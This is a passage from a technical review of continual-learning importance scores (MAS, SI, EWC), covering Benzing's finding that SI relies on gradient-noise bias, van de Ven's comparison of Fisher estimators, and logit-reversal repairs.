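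Memory aware synapses computes a weight's importance by feeding old inputs through the network and measuring, for each input, how fast the sum of the squared outputs changes with that weight. The importance is the average absolute value of this rate over all the inputs.

Measuring the sensitivity of each output separately takes one backward pass per output, so a network with 1,000 classes would need 1,000 passes for each example. Using the squared length $\lVert f\rVert^2$ takes only one. It misses any change that affects the output vector's direction but not its length, but this did little harm in Aljundi and colleagues' tests. In two sequences of two tasks, with three runs of each, accuracy on the first task fell by an average of 0.51 percentage points when each output was measured separately and 0.50 with the squared length.

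Because MAS needs no labels, it can use whatever inputs the network receives after training. It also works on a network that somebody else has trained, whereas SI needs measurements taken during the original training run. Aljundi and colleagues point out that when such a network is fine-tuned, it may rely on some weights that change little, and SI will underestimate their importance. They also count the use of unlabelled data as an advantage over EWC, but this is true only for versions of EWC that use the empirical Fisher, because the Fisher information itself doesn't need true labels.

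The main experiment with memory aware synapses (MAS) took AlexNet, an image-recognition network already trained on the ImageNet dataset, and trained it on eight more tasks, from recognising flowers to reading house numbers. The network was always told which task it faced. With MAS, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.49%, and average accuracy over all eight tasks was about 2% higher than with synaptic intelligence (SI).

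In another test, MAS computed importance from images of a single kind of flower. Forgetting was then 2% for that flower, compared with 8% for the flower dataset as a whole, and accuracy on the last task rose from 69% to 84%. Users of MAS can therefore select what the network keeps by choosing which inputs to compute importance from, and protecting less leaves more room for new tasks.

According to Benzing, the paper's description suggests that the output means the predicted probabilities, but the code uses the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the squared length of the logit vector but not the probabilities, so the logit version can protect a weight from changes that wouldn't affect any prediction. The two versions had almost the same accuracy in Benzing's tests, with 97.3% for probabilities and 97.2% for logits on permuted digits, and 73.7% and 73.9% on CIFAR.

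### How SI counts noise as progress

SI's path integral requires the exact gradient, but ordinary training estimates it from a minibatch, a small random sample of the data. Zenke and colleagues warned that noise in this estimate would make the scores too high, and they usually had to set $c$ below 1 to compensate. Benzing showed that the noise has other effects as well.

Write the minibatch gradient of one weight as $g + \sigma$, where $g$ is the gradient over the full training set and $\sigma$ is noise with an average of zero. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 1, the weight moves by $-(g+\sigma)$. To first order, this lowers the loss by

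$$g\,(g+\sigma), \quad\text{which averages } g^2$$

SI doesn't know $g$, so it uses the same minibatch gradient a second time and records

$$(g+\sigma)^2, \quad\text{which averages } g^2 + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$$

The noise that moved the weight is also in the gradient that judges the move. It is therefore squared, and it can't average out.

If a weight's true gradient is 0 and the gradient noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the weight jitters back and forth, and its true contribution to lowering the loss is 0. But SI multiplies +1 by +1 or −1 by −1 at every step and records a contribution of 1, so after 1,000 steps the weight's tally is 1,000.

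Evaluating each step with a second, independent minibatch removes the bias. In the example, the products are then +1 and −1 equally often and average 0. Benzing used this method to build an unbiased version of SI. He also built a bias-only version, which multiplies each step by the difference between the two minibatch gradients. The true gradient cancels, leaving only noise. If SI works because it tracks each weight's share of the fall in loss, the bias-only version should fail.

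On permuted digits, the bias summed over all weights was five to six times as large as the unbiased part. The unbiased total was almost identical to the total computed with the gradient over the full training set, so the correction works as intended.

### From gradient noise to the Fisher information

Gradient noise can indicate importance because its size differs from weight to weight. At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of individual examples average to zero, but each may still be large. Their mean square then equals their variance, and it is also the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. EWC computed with the true labels would therefore protect the weights with noisy gradients.

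The exact relation depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Zenke and colleagues and Benzing mainly used Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight: $m$, an average of recent gradients, and $v$, an average of their squares. At each step, the weight moves by $-\eta\,m/\sqrt{v}$, so Adam scales every step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. With the usual settings, the current minibatch supplies a tenth of $m$ and earlier minibatches supply the rest. Benzing's derivation then goes as follows:

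1. The current minibatch contributes $0.1\,\eta\,(g+\sigma)/\sqrt{v}$ to the step. Multiplying by the minibatch gradient gives $0.1\,\eta\,(g+\sigma)^2/\sqrt{v}$.
2. The rest of the product comes from earlier gradients. Benzing assumes that it is small, which requires $0.1\,\sigma^2$ to be much larger than $0.9\,m\,g$. In other words, noise must dominate the true gradient.
3. Adding up the steps, and writing $v_T$ for the value of $v$ at the end of training, gives

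$$\omega \approx \frac{0.1\,\eta}{\sqrt{v_T}}\sum_t \sqrt{\frac{v_T}{v_t}}\;(g_t+\sigma_t)^2$$

4. Gradients usually shrink during training, so $\sqrt{v_T/v_t}$ is small for early steps. The sum is then a total of squared gradients that favours recent ones, much like $v_T$ itself. Benzing assumes that the two are proportional, with the same constant for every weight.
5. The score is therefore proportional to $v_T/\sqrt{v_T} = \sqrt{v_T}$.

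When training uses Adam, a weight's SI score depends on its squared gradient divided by the gradient's typical size, so the score scales with that typical size. Doubling all of a weight's gradients would double its SI score but quadruple its Fisher information.

Relating $\sqrt{v_T}$ to the square root of the Fisher information requires further assumptions. Adam squares the average gradient of a minibatch, whereas the empirical Fisher averages the squares of single-example gradients. For a minibatch of $b$ examples, the squared average is roughly $1/b$ times the average of the squares if the noise is large enough. The empirical Fisher may also differ from the Fisher information unless the network classifies its training data correctly and confidently. The derivation also assumes a constant learning rate and a penalty too weak to change the steps much.

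SI's division by squared distance, which is supposed to turn credit into curvature, could also break the relation. But it had almost no effect on permuted digits, the method's best-known benchmark, because the weights moved so little that $\xi$, set to 0.1, made up nearly the whole denominator. SI therefore divided every score by about the same number.

Benzing checked the result by correlating SI's scores with $\sqrt{v_T}$ across weights. The correlation was close to 1 on permuted digits and about 0.9 on the first CIFAR task. It dropped on later CIFAR tasks, where the penalty was strong, but was nearly 1 in two control experiments with weaker penalties.

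MAS is also related to the square root of the Fisher information, but for a different reason. If the network gives almost all its probability to one label, the MAS score for an input is roughly proportional to the absolute gradient of that label's log-probability. If the network is also about equally confident on all inputs, the average score is roughly proportional to the mean absolute gradient, while the Fisher information is the mean squared gradient. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the mean absolute value is always about 0.8 times the square root of the mean square. So if the gradients of every weight follow such a distribution, MAS is roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher information.

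This can fail when the curves have different shapes. Suppose one weight has a gradient of +1 or −1 on every example, and another has a gradient of +10 or −10 on 1% of examples and zero on the rest. Both have a Fisher information of 1, but their mean absolute gradients are 1 and 0.1, so MAS would protect the second weight only a tenth as strongly. Such differences were evidently not large in Benzing's networks, where the correlation between MAS and the square root of the Fisher was around 0.9 on permuted digits and close to 1 on CIFAR.

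### The accuracy tests

Benzing closely followed Zenke and colleagues' set-up, with ten permuted-digit tasks and the same six CIFAR tasks, and tuned the penalty strength separately for each score. On CIFAR, the network received the task identity of each image. The table gives average test accuracy over all tasks at the end of training. Standard errors are 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

| Importance score | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
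|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, bias only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| SI, unbiased | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Second-order synapses ($\sqrt{v_T}$) | 97.3% | 74.1% |
| MAS | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of the Fisher | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |
| SI, batches of 2,048 | 96.2% | 70.0% |
| Second-order synapses, batches of 2,048 | 97.1% | 74.4% |

The bias-only version matched SI on digits and did slightly better on CIFAR, although it contains no information about how much any weight lowered the loss. Removing the bias lowered performance by 0.9 points on digits and 1.9 on CIFAR. Benzing concludes that SI relies on its bias and not on the path integral.

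The results show that the bias is enough to produce SI's performance, but they don't show that the path integral is useless. The unbiased version still reached 96.3% on digits, while giving every weight the same importance reached only 88%. The unbiased version is also handicapped by noise, which is large compared with the true contributions and makes its scores less reliable than scores computed from the full gradient at every step. The accuracy tests didn't include a full-gradient version.

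Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two scores are the same. A weight with 100 times the Fisher information of another gets 100 times the protection under EWC but only ten times under the square root of the Fisher information, yet the accuracies were almost equal. Apparently, a wide range of scores can give similar accuracy on these benchmarks.

The correlations are better evidence, though a few very important weights can dominate them. On the first CIFAR task, before the division by squared distance, even the unbiased version of SI correlated strongly with $\sqrt{v_T}$. That correlation fell to 0.5 after Benzing removed the 5% of weights with the highest unbiased scores, while the correlation for ordinary SI was 0.9 after the same procedure.

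The test with large batches is the most convincing because Benzing predicted its result from the theory. A larger batch has less noise, which should bring SI closer to the path integral it was designed to measure. This should help if SI's success comes from the path integral and hurt if it comes from the noise. When the batch size rose from 256 to 2,048 examples, SI's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.2% on digits and from 74.4% to 70.0% on CIFAR.

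Benzing's replacement, second-order synapses, stayed at 97.1% and 74.4%. Both methods used the same batch size, so the difference can't come from large batches making the network itself worse. In its simple form, second-order synapses takes its importance scores directly from Adam's running average of squared gradients. *Fishers for Free?*, a 2025 paper, also uses this average as a Fisher estimate. For large batches, the method averages the squared difference between the gradients of two independent minibatches, which isolates the noise. This doubles the number of gradient calculations during training, unless each batch is split in half.

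The derivation also suggests ways SI could fail unnoticed. SI sums each weight's contributions over training instead of averaging them, so it may protect a small dataset less than a large one because training takes fewer steps. It may also protect an easy task less, because the gradients shrink quickly. With plain gradient descent, the score is close to a sum of squared gradients, without the square root, and a falling learning rate makes early training count more. An optimiser that divided by $v$ instead of $\sqrt{v}$ would give every weight about the same importance. Benzing didn't test most of these predictions, though SI performed about as well as before on permuted digits with gradient descent and momentum.

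The three scores have quite different motivations but measure nearly the same thing, at least for confident networks trained with Adam on small, noisy batches. SI also works for a different reason than the one its inventors gave. Someone who believed their explanation would try to improve SI with more accurate gradients, and would probably make it worse.

There is still no good explanation of why the square root should work as well as the Fisher itself. Benzing sketches a Bayesian argument based on uncertainty about where the minimum lies, but notes that it applies to larger gradients than those in these experiments.

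### Later evidence

Work on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, gives some support to the link between SI and the Fisher. Ehret, Henning and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to copy patterns of bits. The Fisher scores rose with the amount the network had to remember, but not with sequence length alone, and SI's scores showed the same trend.

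Peire, Li and Schuller (2026) tested SI's sensitivity to noise more directly in *Affect and Effect*, where they trained networks to recognise emotions from electrical recordings of the brain. As they reduced the batch size, gradient noise and SI's path integral grew together, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.91 on two datasets. MAS was less affected. Its scores correlated moderately with batch size on one dataset and not at all on the other.

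This fits Benzing's account but tests only part of it, since Peire and colleagues didn't test whether the noise is what makes SI work. Smaller batches also mean more steps per pass through the data, which can enlarge SI's sum by itself. If all the scores grow by the same factor, a smaller penalty strength cancels the effect.

Aryal (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?*, found that MAS and EWC respond differently when their importance estimates are smoothed. The study moved each estimate part of the way towards the average for its group of weights, which reduces random error. On 20 permuted-digit tasks, this raised EWC's accuracy by 19.6 points when the Fisher came from only 10 examples, but the gain vanished with 1,000. MAS still gained about one point with 1,000 examples, and Aryal takes this remaining gain as a sign that the MAS score itself is biased. The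 effect is small, and Aryal found no such gain for MAS on a CIFAR-100 benchmark, but it suggests that the two scores aren't fully interchangeable.

The implementation in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) still has the bias Benzing described, because the gradient and the step come from the same minibatch. It records the gradient before adding any penalties and sets negative importance to zero. Benzing also had to set negative importance to zero to reproduce the original paper's results, though that paper doesn't mention doing so.

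### Training without task boundaries

SI updates its tally throughout training, which suits a learner that never stops, but Zenke and Laborieux point out that it still requires a signal at the end of each task. It adds the new scores to the total, moves the anchor and resets the tally only at that point.

In *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity*, Sawada and Tani (2026) trained a network on three repeated arm movements from a continuous stream of recorded demonstrations, with no signal when the movement changed. They measured retention by how often the network could still generate a movement that hadn't appeared in its last 500 observations. Retention was 0.0% without protection and at most 0.4% with SI at penalty strengths that still let the network learn. Stronger penalties prevented learning. Sawada and Tani's own method, which slows learning when the network already predicts its input well, reached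 23.1%.

This is a poor test of SI as Zenke and colleagues designed it. Sawada and Tani ran it with only one network initialisation, and without task boundaries they had to choose another anchor. They used the network's initial random weights. The penalty therefore pulled important weights back towards their untrained values, and a stronger penalty would probably erase the learned movements rather than preserve them. Regularly updating the anchor to more recent weights would avoid this, but someone would have to choose how often, and a badly timed update could anchor the network to weights that have already lost an earlier movement.

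## Five ways of computing the Fisher information, compared on the same benchmark

Publicly shared EWC code computes the Fisher information in several ways. In 2025, van de Ven tested five of these methods on the same networks and tasks. The choice of method changed the best accuracy by less than two percentage points, but it changed the best penalty strength $\lambda$ much more, sometimes by orders of magnitude. A $\lambda$ that suits one implementation may therefore have almost no effect in another.

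### The estimators

All five versions start from $s_i(x,y)$, the slope of the log-probability of label $y$ along weight $i$, taken at the anchor. They differ in which examples and labels they use, and in whether they square the slopes before or after adding them.

The exact version goes through all $N$ old examples and weights every possible label by the probability the network gives it:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{y=1}^{C} p(y|x)\,s_i(x,y)^2$$

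For each image, every possible label needs its own backward pass, which computes the slope of the network's output with respect to every weight. With $N$ images and $C$ classes, that is $NC$ passes. For 10,000 images, two classes require 20,000 passes and 1,000 classes require ten million.

The same formula also works on a random subset of the old examples. Van de Ven tried a subset of 500, which takes $500C$ passes, and knew of only one earlier study that had done this.

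Another way to save computation is to keep all the examples but draw a single label $\hat{y}_x$ for each one from the network's predicted probabilities:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} s_i(x,\hat{y}_x)^2$$

This sampled version takes $N$ passes, however many classes there are. It gives the right answer on average, but the random labels add noise.

The empirical Fisher also takes $N$ passes, but it uses the label $y_x$ that came with the data:

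$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} s_i(x,y_x)^2$$

Finally, the minibatch version divides the old data into $M$ small batches, adds up the slopes within each batch $B$, and only then squares:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{B}\Big(\sum_{x\in B} s_i(x,y_x)\Big)^2$$

It needs one pass per batch, so 10,000 images in batches of 128 take only 79 passes.

The exact Fisher information can be 99 times the empirical Fisher for a single image with two possible labels. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and the difference between its two logits has a slope of 100 along some weight. The log-probability then has a slope of 1 for the correct label and −99 for the wrong one. The exact Fisher is $0.99 \times 1^2 + 0.01 \times 99^2 = 99$, while the empirical Fisher is $1^2 = 1$.

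The sampled version gives a value of 1 in 99% of draws and 9,801 in the rest, which averages 99. But over 500 such images, sampling would pick the wrong label only about five times, and those few draws would supply nearly the whole estimate. Three such draws would give an average of about 60, and eight would give about 158. The exact version doesn't have this noise, so it can work with fewer examples.

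### Why programs square the sum

A normal training step needs only the total gradient of a batch, and deep-learning software is built to compute that total quickly. In a fully connected layer, each example's gradient is the product of the signals coming into the layer and the error signals coming back from the output. The software stacks these signals into two matrices, with one row per example, and multiplies them. The multiplication also sums over the examples, so the software never stores their separate gradients.

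Most people square the gradients one by one by running the network on a single example at a time, which doesn't use the hardware's ability to process many examples in parallel. For a fully connected layer, the sum of the squared gradients can be computed for a whole batch at once by squaring the entries of two matrices, the layer's inputs and the gradients with respect to its outputs, before multiplying them. The BackPACK library adds calculations of this kind to PyTorch, but it doesn't cover every type of layer, and *Fishers for Free?* gives layer normalisation as an example of one it lacks.

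The minibatch version avoids the problem by squaring the total gradient that PyTorch already provides. According to van de Ven, the popular continual-learning libraries Avalanche and PyCIL both used this version, which probably makes it the most common.

Squaring the sum of a minibatch's gradients can give a very different result from averaging the squared gradients of its examples. If two examples have gradients of +3 and −3, their mean squared gradient is 9, so the weight matters to both. But their sum is 0, so the minibatch version would give the weight no protection.

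Errors this bad are less likely over many batches. The square of a batch's summed gradient contains each example's squared gradient plus the products of different examples' gradients. At a minimum of the loss, the gradients average to zero over the dataset, so in random batches these products are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel. The remaining squares give a noisy version of the empirical Fisher. For batches of $b$ examples, it is about $b$ times too large if the code adds the gradients and about $b$ times too small if it averages them. Larger batches leave fewer squared batch gradients to average, and with the whole dataset in one batch every importance would be zero.

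The shortcut becomes unbiased, once the factor of $b$ is corrected, if the labels are sampled from the network's own probabilities. For any input, the slopes weighted by those probabilities sum to zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. In the two-label example, $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-99) = 0$. The unwanted products therefore average to zero, even away from a minimum. *Fishers for Free?* takes this result from earlier work by Lin and colleagues. Few EWC programs seem to use it, since the usual minibatch code takes its labels from the data.

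### Results on split MNIST and split CIFAR-10

Van de Ven used split MNIST and split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small photographs into five tasks of two classes each. Both tests were task-incremental, with a separate output layer for every task. The MNIST network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 400 units. The CIFAR-10 network was a small version of ResNet-18, a standard image network, with no pretraining. Each task had 2,000 training steps. Van de Ven ran every version with 30 random seeds over a wide range of penalty strengths, and always used the single running penalty that Huszár recommended.

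The table gives average test accuracy after the last task, at the best penalty strength for each version, with standard errors for CIFAR-10. The number of backward passes is for one CIFAR-10 task, which has 10,000 training images.

| Version | Passes per task | Split CIFAR-10 | Total time | Split MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 20,000 | 84.91% (± 0.65) | 972 s | 99.12% |
| Exact, 500 examples | 1,000 | 84.57% (± 0.72) | 668 s | 98.93% |
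| Sampled label | 10,000 | 83.77% (± 0.72) | 817 s | 99.12% |
| Empirical | 10,000 | 83.28% (± 0.77) | 817 s | 99.12% |
| Minibatches of 128 | 79 | 83.38% (± 0.66) | 667 s | 99.11% |
| No penalty | 0 | 69.53% (± 1.34) | 627 s | 85.41% |

On split MNIST, the best scores are almost the same. On split CIFAR-10, van de Ven considers the exact version substantially better than the approximations, but its 1.63-point lead over the empirical version is only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs were independent, short of the two that researchers usually want. Even the worst version gives about nine-tenths of the improvement over no penalty.

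The times are a better reason to prefer the exact version on 500 examples. It took only one second longer than the minibatch shortcut on CIFAR-10 and the same time on MNIST, so the shortcut saves almost no time here. Most of the 40 seconds that both add to unprotected training must come from applying the penalty at every step.

Van de Ven advises computing the Fisher exactly and using fewer examples if computing time is short. This works well with two classes, but the number of passes grows with the number of classes. With 10,000 images and 20 classes, the exact version on 500 examples takes as many passes as drawing one label for every image. With 1,000 classes, it takes 50 times as many. The comparison also has no sampled version on 1,000 images, which would have used as many passes as the exact version on 500.

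### A penalty strength that doesn't transfer

The best value of $\lambda$ varied far more than the best accuracy. On split MNIST, the minibatch version needed a value orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. This would be expected if the code averages the gradients in each batch, as PyTorch's standard loss functions do, although van de Ven's formula adds them. Averaging over 128 examples makes the importance estimates roughly 128 times smaller. They are smaller still if the network fits its training labels confidently, because the data's labels then give smaller slopes than the full sum over labels, as in the two-label example.

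Someone who copies $\lambda$ from a paper that used a different version may therefore get a penalty hundreds of times too weak or too strong. A new method could then beat the EWC baseline simply because of a missing scale factor. Van de Ven thinks many published EWC results could be improved, and asks researchers to describe how they compute the Fisher and to stop borrowing settings from other papers.

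Recent papers still have these problems. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) takes its range of penalty strengths, 12 to 175, from Schwarz and colleagues' 2018 work. It describes the Fisher only as the squared gradients of the parameters, so it is unclear whether the gradients are squared before or after they are summed over a batch. The best value was 25, well inside the range, so the borrowed settings may have done no harm.

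The EWC baseline in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* is more doubtful. The search covered penalty strengths of 10, 50, 100 and 400. The lowest worked best on permuted MNIST and the highest on split MNIST, so better values may well lie outside this range. The paper also cites van de Ven as showing that EWC needs large batches to estimate the Fisher, but in van de Ven's tests 500 examples did nearly as well as the full dataset.

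### The case against the empirical Fisher

The empirical Fisher is popular partly because people think the exact Fisher takes too much computation. Van de Ven traces the empirical version's use in EWC to Chaudhry and colleagues, who made this argument and added that the two should behave alike once the network has learned its task well. *Unbiased Online Curvature Approximation for Regularized Graph Continual Learning* (2025) still describes true labels, which the empirical Fisher uses, as a common choice and sampled labels as an alternative.

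Researchers in optimisation had objected to the empirical Fisher for years. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, warned that it is much less useful than the Fisher information as a measure of curvature. Kunstner and colleagues made the fullest case in 2019, pointing out that when a network fits every training example perfectly, all the individual gradients are zero, so the empirical Fisher is zero too. The Hessian generally isn't zero there, and that is where the Fisher information is closest to it, so the two versions of the Fisher differ in the very setting where EWC is meant to use them.

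Chaudhry and colleagues' argument holds provided that the network can represent the true probabilities of the labels and there is enough data, relative to the network's capacity, for training to find them. In the two-label example, suppose the network is 99% confident on each of 100 images. If its preferred label is right for 99 of them and wrong for one, the empirical Fisher averages $(99 \times 1 + 9{,}801)/100 = 99$, the same as the exact version. If the network has fitted all 100 labels, the average is 1.

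High accuracy doesn't guarantee either condition. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regression to artificial data. In one case, the model could represent the true probabilities, and the two matrices agreed well at the minimum despite an accuracy of only 73%. In two other cases, the model couldn't represent them, and the matrices differed clearly despite accuracy of at least 85%. Deep networks are flexible enough that the first condition is less of a worry. The second is more serious because large networks can often fit their training labels almost perfectly, which shrinks the empirical Fisher towards zero.

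The shrinkage is greatest for the examples that the network has learned best, which changes how much protection each weight gets relative to the others. A larger $\lambda$ would make up for the shrinkage only if it were by the same factor everywhere.

Some of Kunstner and colleagues' objections to the empirical Fisher matter less for EWC. Their main concern was natural gradient descent, a training method that multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher. Where the empirical Fisher is too small, its inverse is too large, and the steps can be badly wrong, especially early in training. EWC computes the Fisher only after training and never inverts it, which may help explain why the empirical version did so little harm in van de Ven's tests.

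Their point about computation does apply. Using a label drawn from the network takes the same number of passes as using the true one, so saving time is no reason to prefer the empirical Fisher. If one draw per input is too noisy, they suggest computing the slope of each logit once and combining these slopes with the predicted probabilities, instead of drawing many labels, which repeats most of the work. With two classes, one pass for the difference between the logits is enough, so the exact version in the table could have used half as many passes.

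They also warn against using the network's most likely label instead of one sampled from its predictions. This removes the sampling noise but biases the estimate. For a network that predicts numbers and trains on squared error, the most likely output is the prediction itself, so the slope of the loss is always zero and no weight is protected.

The confusion persists in recent work. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines the Fisher information with labels from the data, which is actually the empirical Fisher. *SLE-FNO* (2026) justifies the empirical version partly on the grounds that the true data distribution is unknown. But every version here uses the old training inputs in place of that distribution, and the label probabilities can be computed by running the network.

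### Language models

For a language model, a label is a token, which is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position, so the exact version needs one gradient per vocabulary entry per position. If the old task has 64 examples with answers of 100 tokens each, and the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, the exact version needs 640 million backward passes. At ten passes a second, this would take about two years.

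Drawing one token per position from the model makes the calculation manageable. The unwanted products of gradients from different positions then cancel on average, so a single backward pass can cover all the positions in an answer, and the 64 examples need only 64 passes. The estimate will be noisy, but repeating it with new draws reduces the noise, and ten repetitions would take only about a minute at the same speed.

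Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, compared sampled and true labels in this setting on Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, using 64 examples per task. A second test used a pretrained image network that learned ten tasks of 20 classes each. Wiest rescaled every set of importance estimates to the same average, so that a difference in overall size couldn't favour either kind of label, and chose $\lambda$ on separate validation data.

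EWC with sampled labels scored 0.55 points higher than EWC with true labels on the language tasks and 0.61 points higher on the images, but both 95% confidence intervals include zero. The language test was unlikely to show a difference, because EWC with true labels scored 57.0%, the same as training with no penalty. On the images, EWC raised accuracy from 28% to about 64% with either kind of label. The best $\lambda$ for both versions on the images was the largest value tried, so stronger penalties might have changed the result.

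### Reusing the optimiser's running average

Li and colleagues, in *Fishers for Free?*, tested whether Adam's running average of squared gradients, $v$, could replace a separate calculation of the Fisher. At each training step, Adam updates it by

$$v \leftarrow \beta v + (1-\beta)\,\bar{g}^{\,2}$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient of the current minibatch and $\beta$ is usually 0.999. When training ends, $v$ is sitting in memory, and using it takes less than a second. Computing the Fisher for EWC on split CIFAR-100, which has ten tasks of ten classes, took Li and colleagues about 21 minutes.

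The running average has the weaknesses of the minibatch version, and it also includes gradients from earlier in training, when the weights had different values. With $\beta = 0.999$, a gradient's contribution falls to about 37% after 1,000 further steps. (The paper gives a figure of about 10,000 steps, which would require $\beta = 0.9999$.)

Li and colleagues tested Adam's average in five kinds of application that use the diagonal of the Fisher. They compared it with the empirical Fisher, so their results don't show how either one compares with the exact version. When they removed 75% of an image network's weights, accuracy was 63.9% with Adam's average, 64.8% with the empirical Fisher and 58.8% with random choices. When they used the same three methods to choose which half of a language model's fine-tuned weights to keep, the mean scores were 82.3, 82.4 and 73.2, respectively. Both applications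 need only a ranking of the weights, so the overall size of the importance estimates has no effect.

The scale of the Fisher estimate matters in EWC. Li and colleagues got the best results by multiplying Adam's running average of squared gradients by the number of examples used to compute the Fisher, though they had no theoretical reason for this factor. The table gives their results on task-incremental tests.

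| Benchmark | Empirical Fisher | Adam's average, rescaled | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 99.59% | 98.59% | 95.93% |
| Permuted MNIST | 94.55% | 94.47% | 78.17% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96% | 75.30% | 61.82% |

In Li and colleagues' figures, Adam's average does slightly worse than the Fisher in all three tests, although they describe it as slightly better. It still does much better than no penalty on the two harder benchmarks. On the class-incremental version of permuted MNIST, however, it scored only 29.6%, compared with 48.3% for the Fisher and 46.7% for no penalty.

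Without the rescaling, Adam's raw average and the $\lambda$ that suited the Fisher gave 61.53% accuracy on split CIFAR-100, no better than using no penalty. The importance estimates ranked the weights in the same order as before, and only their size was wrong. Copying a penalty strength from one EWC program to another risks the same failure.

Li and colleagues also investigated the cause of the small remaining loss of accuracy. When they squared summed gradients at the end of training instead of using Adam's running average, accuracy on split CIFAR-100 was 75.38%, almost unchanged. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.95, so that the average covered only about the last 20 steps, reduced accuracy to 72.80%. Including old gradients therefore seems to do less harm than averaging over too few steps.

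Adam's average is usually available only to whoever trained the network, because people who release a model's weights seldom release the optimiser state. From the second task on, the training gradient also includes the gradient of the penalty. Unless the program leaves that part out of the average, weights that are already strongly protected can gain importance just because the penalty pulled on them.

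## Why well-learned examples lose their protection, and two repairs

Most EWC implementations compute importance from the labels in the data, which gives the least weight to the examples the network has learned best. Two papers from 2026 try to correct this. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, reverse the network's logits while computing importance. Wiest divides each example's contribution by the size of its gradient. Both report gains over plain EWC, but they disagree about how well reversing the logits works. EWC's very poor scores in class-incremental tests probably also arise because the network never trains on old and new classes together, which neither repair addresses.

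### A gradient that shrinks with confidence

For a standard classifier, the slope of the loss along the logit of class $k$ is the predicted probability minus the label:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The slope along any weight is the sum, over all logits, of each logit's gap times the weight's effect on that logit. If the network gives the right answer with near certainty, every gap is close to zero. The example then adds almost nothing to the importance of any weight, including the weights that produce the right answer.

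If there are two classes and a weight changes the difference between their logits at a rate of 1, an example whose true label gets a probability of 99% adds $0.01^2 = 0.0001$ to the empirical Fisher and $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$ to the exact Fisher. An example whose true label gets only 60% adds $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to the empirical Fisher, which is 1,600 times as much. The ratio is about 24 for the exact Fisher, so using it greatly reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it.

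These small numbers reflect a loss that really is flat for a well-learned example, but only near the anchor. At 99% confidence the two logits differ by about 4.6. If training on a new task removes that difference, the network gives both classes equal probability, and the loss on the example rises by about 0.68. A quadratic penalty predicts a rise of about 0.10 if it uses the exact Fisher and 0.001 if it uses the empirical Fisher.

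A larger $\lambda$ can offset the overall shrinkage, but not the imbalance between examples. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, encountered the shrinkage on split MNIST, where EWC needed penalty strengths several orders of magnitude larger than usual. They suggested in a footnote that two digits are so easy to tell apart that the gradients, and therefore the Fisher, are tiny by the end of training. With the larger strengths, EWC reached 98.6% in the task-incremental test, on which several earlier papers had reported poor results. Liu and Chang write that they found EWC's vanishing gradients "for the first time", but this overlooks both the footnote and Kunstner and colleagues' point that the empirical Fisher is zero on perfectly fitted data.

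### Reversing the logits

Liu and Chang also criticise memory aware synapses (MAS), in this case for protecting some weights too much. MAS measures how sensitive the logits are, so its scores don't vanish when the network is confident. But the slope of its measure along a logit is proportional to the logit, so a large negative logit gets as much protection as a large positive one. Suppose the logits for three classes are 8, 0 and −8. The third class has a probability of about one in ten million, and raising its logit to −7 barely changes the probabilities, yet MAS protects that logit as strongly as the first. Liu and Chang call this redundant protection and argue that it makes new tasks harder to learn.

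It's unclear how much harm this does. Benzing found almost the same accuracy whether MAS used logits or probabilities, though neither of his benchmarks required a choice between old and new classes. When that choice is required, the prediction depends on how an old class's logit compares with the new ones, so its absolute size matters and some of the extra protection may be useful.

Liu and Chang's method, EWC Done Right (EWC-DR), reverses the sign of every logit before computing the loss, but only while measuring importance. This turns a confident right answer into a confident wrong one, which produces a large gradient. In the two-class example, the reversed network gives the true label a probability of 1%, and the contribution rises from 0.0001 to 0.98. With two classes, an example whose true label has probability $p$ contributes $(1-p)^2$ under EWC and $p^2$ under EWC-DR, so examples that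 the network gets wrong now contribute almost nothing.

With more classes, reversal can cause the same problem that Liu and Chang find in MAS. The reversed probabilities go mainly to the class with the lowest logit. If the logits are 8, 0 and −8 and the first class is correct, the slopes for the first and third classes are both close to 1 in size, so the ruled-out third class gets as much protection as the correct one. Liu and Chang assume that the reversed probability of each wrong class stays small, which requires many classes to have similarly low logits.

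Their measurements suggest that this was roughly true on CIFAR-100. Using images of one class, they added up the importance of the final-layer weights belonging to each of five classes. EWC-DR gave the correct class 41.4 and the next highest 11.1, while MAS gave them 25.5 and 18.1. EWC gave the correct class only 0.219, but this was 56% of its total over the five classes, close to EWC-DR's 62%. The main difference between EWC and EWC-DR in this layer is therefore a scale factor of nearly 200, which $\lambda$ can correct for.

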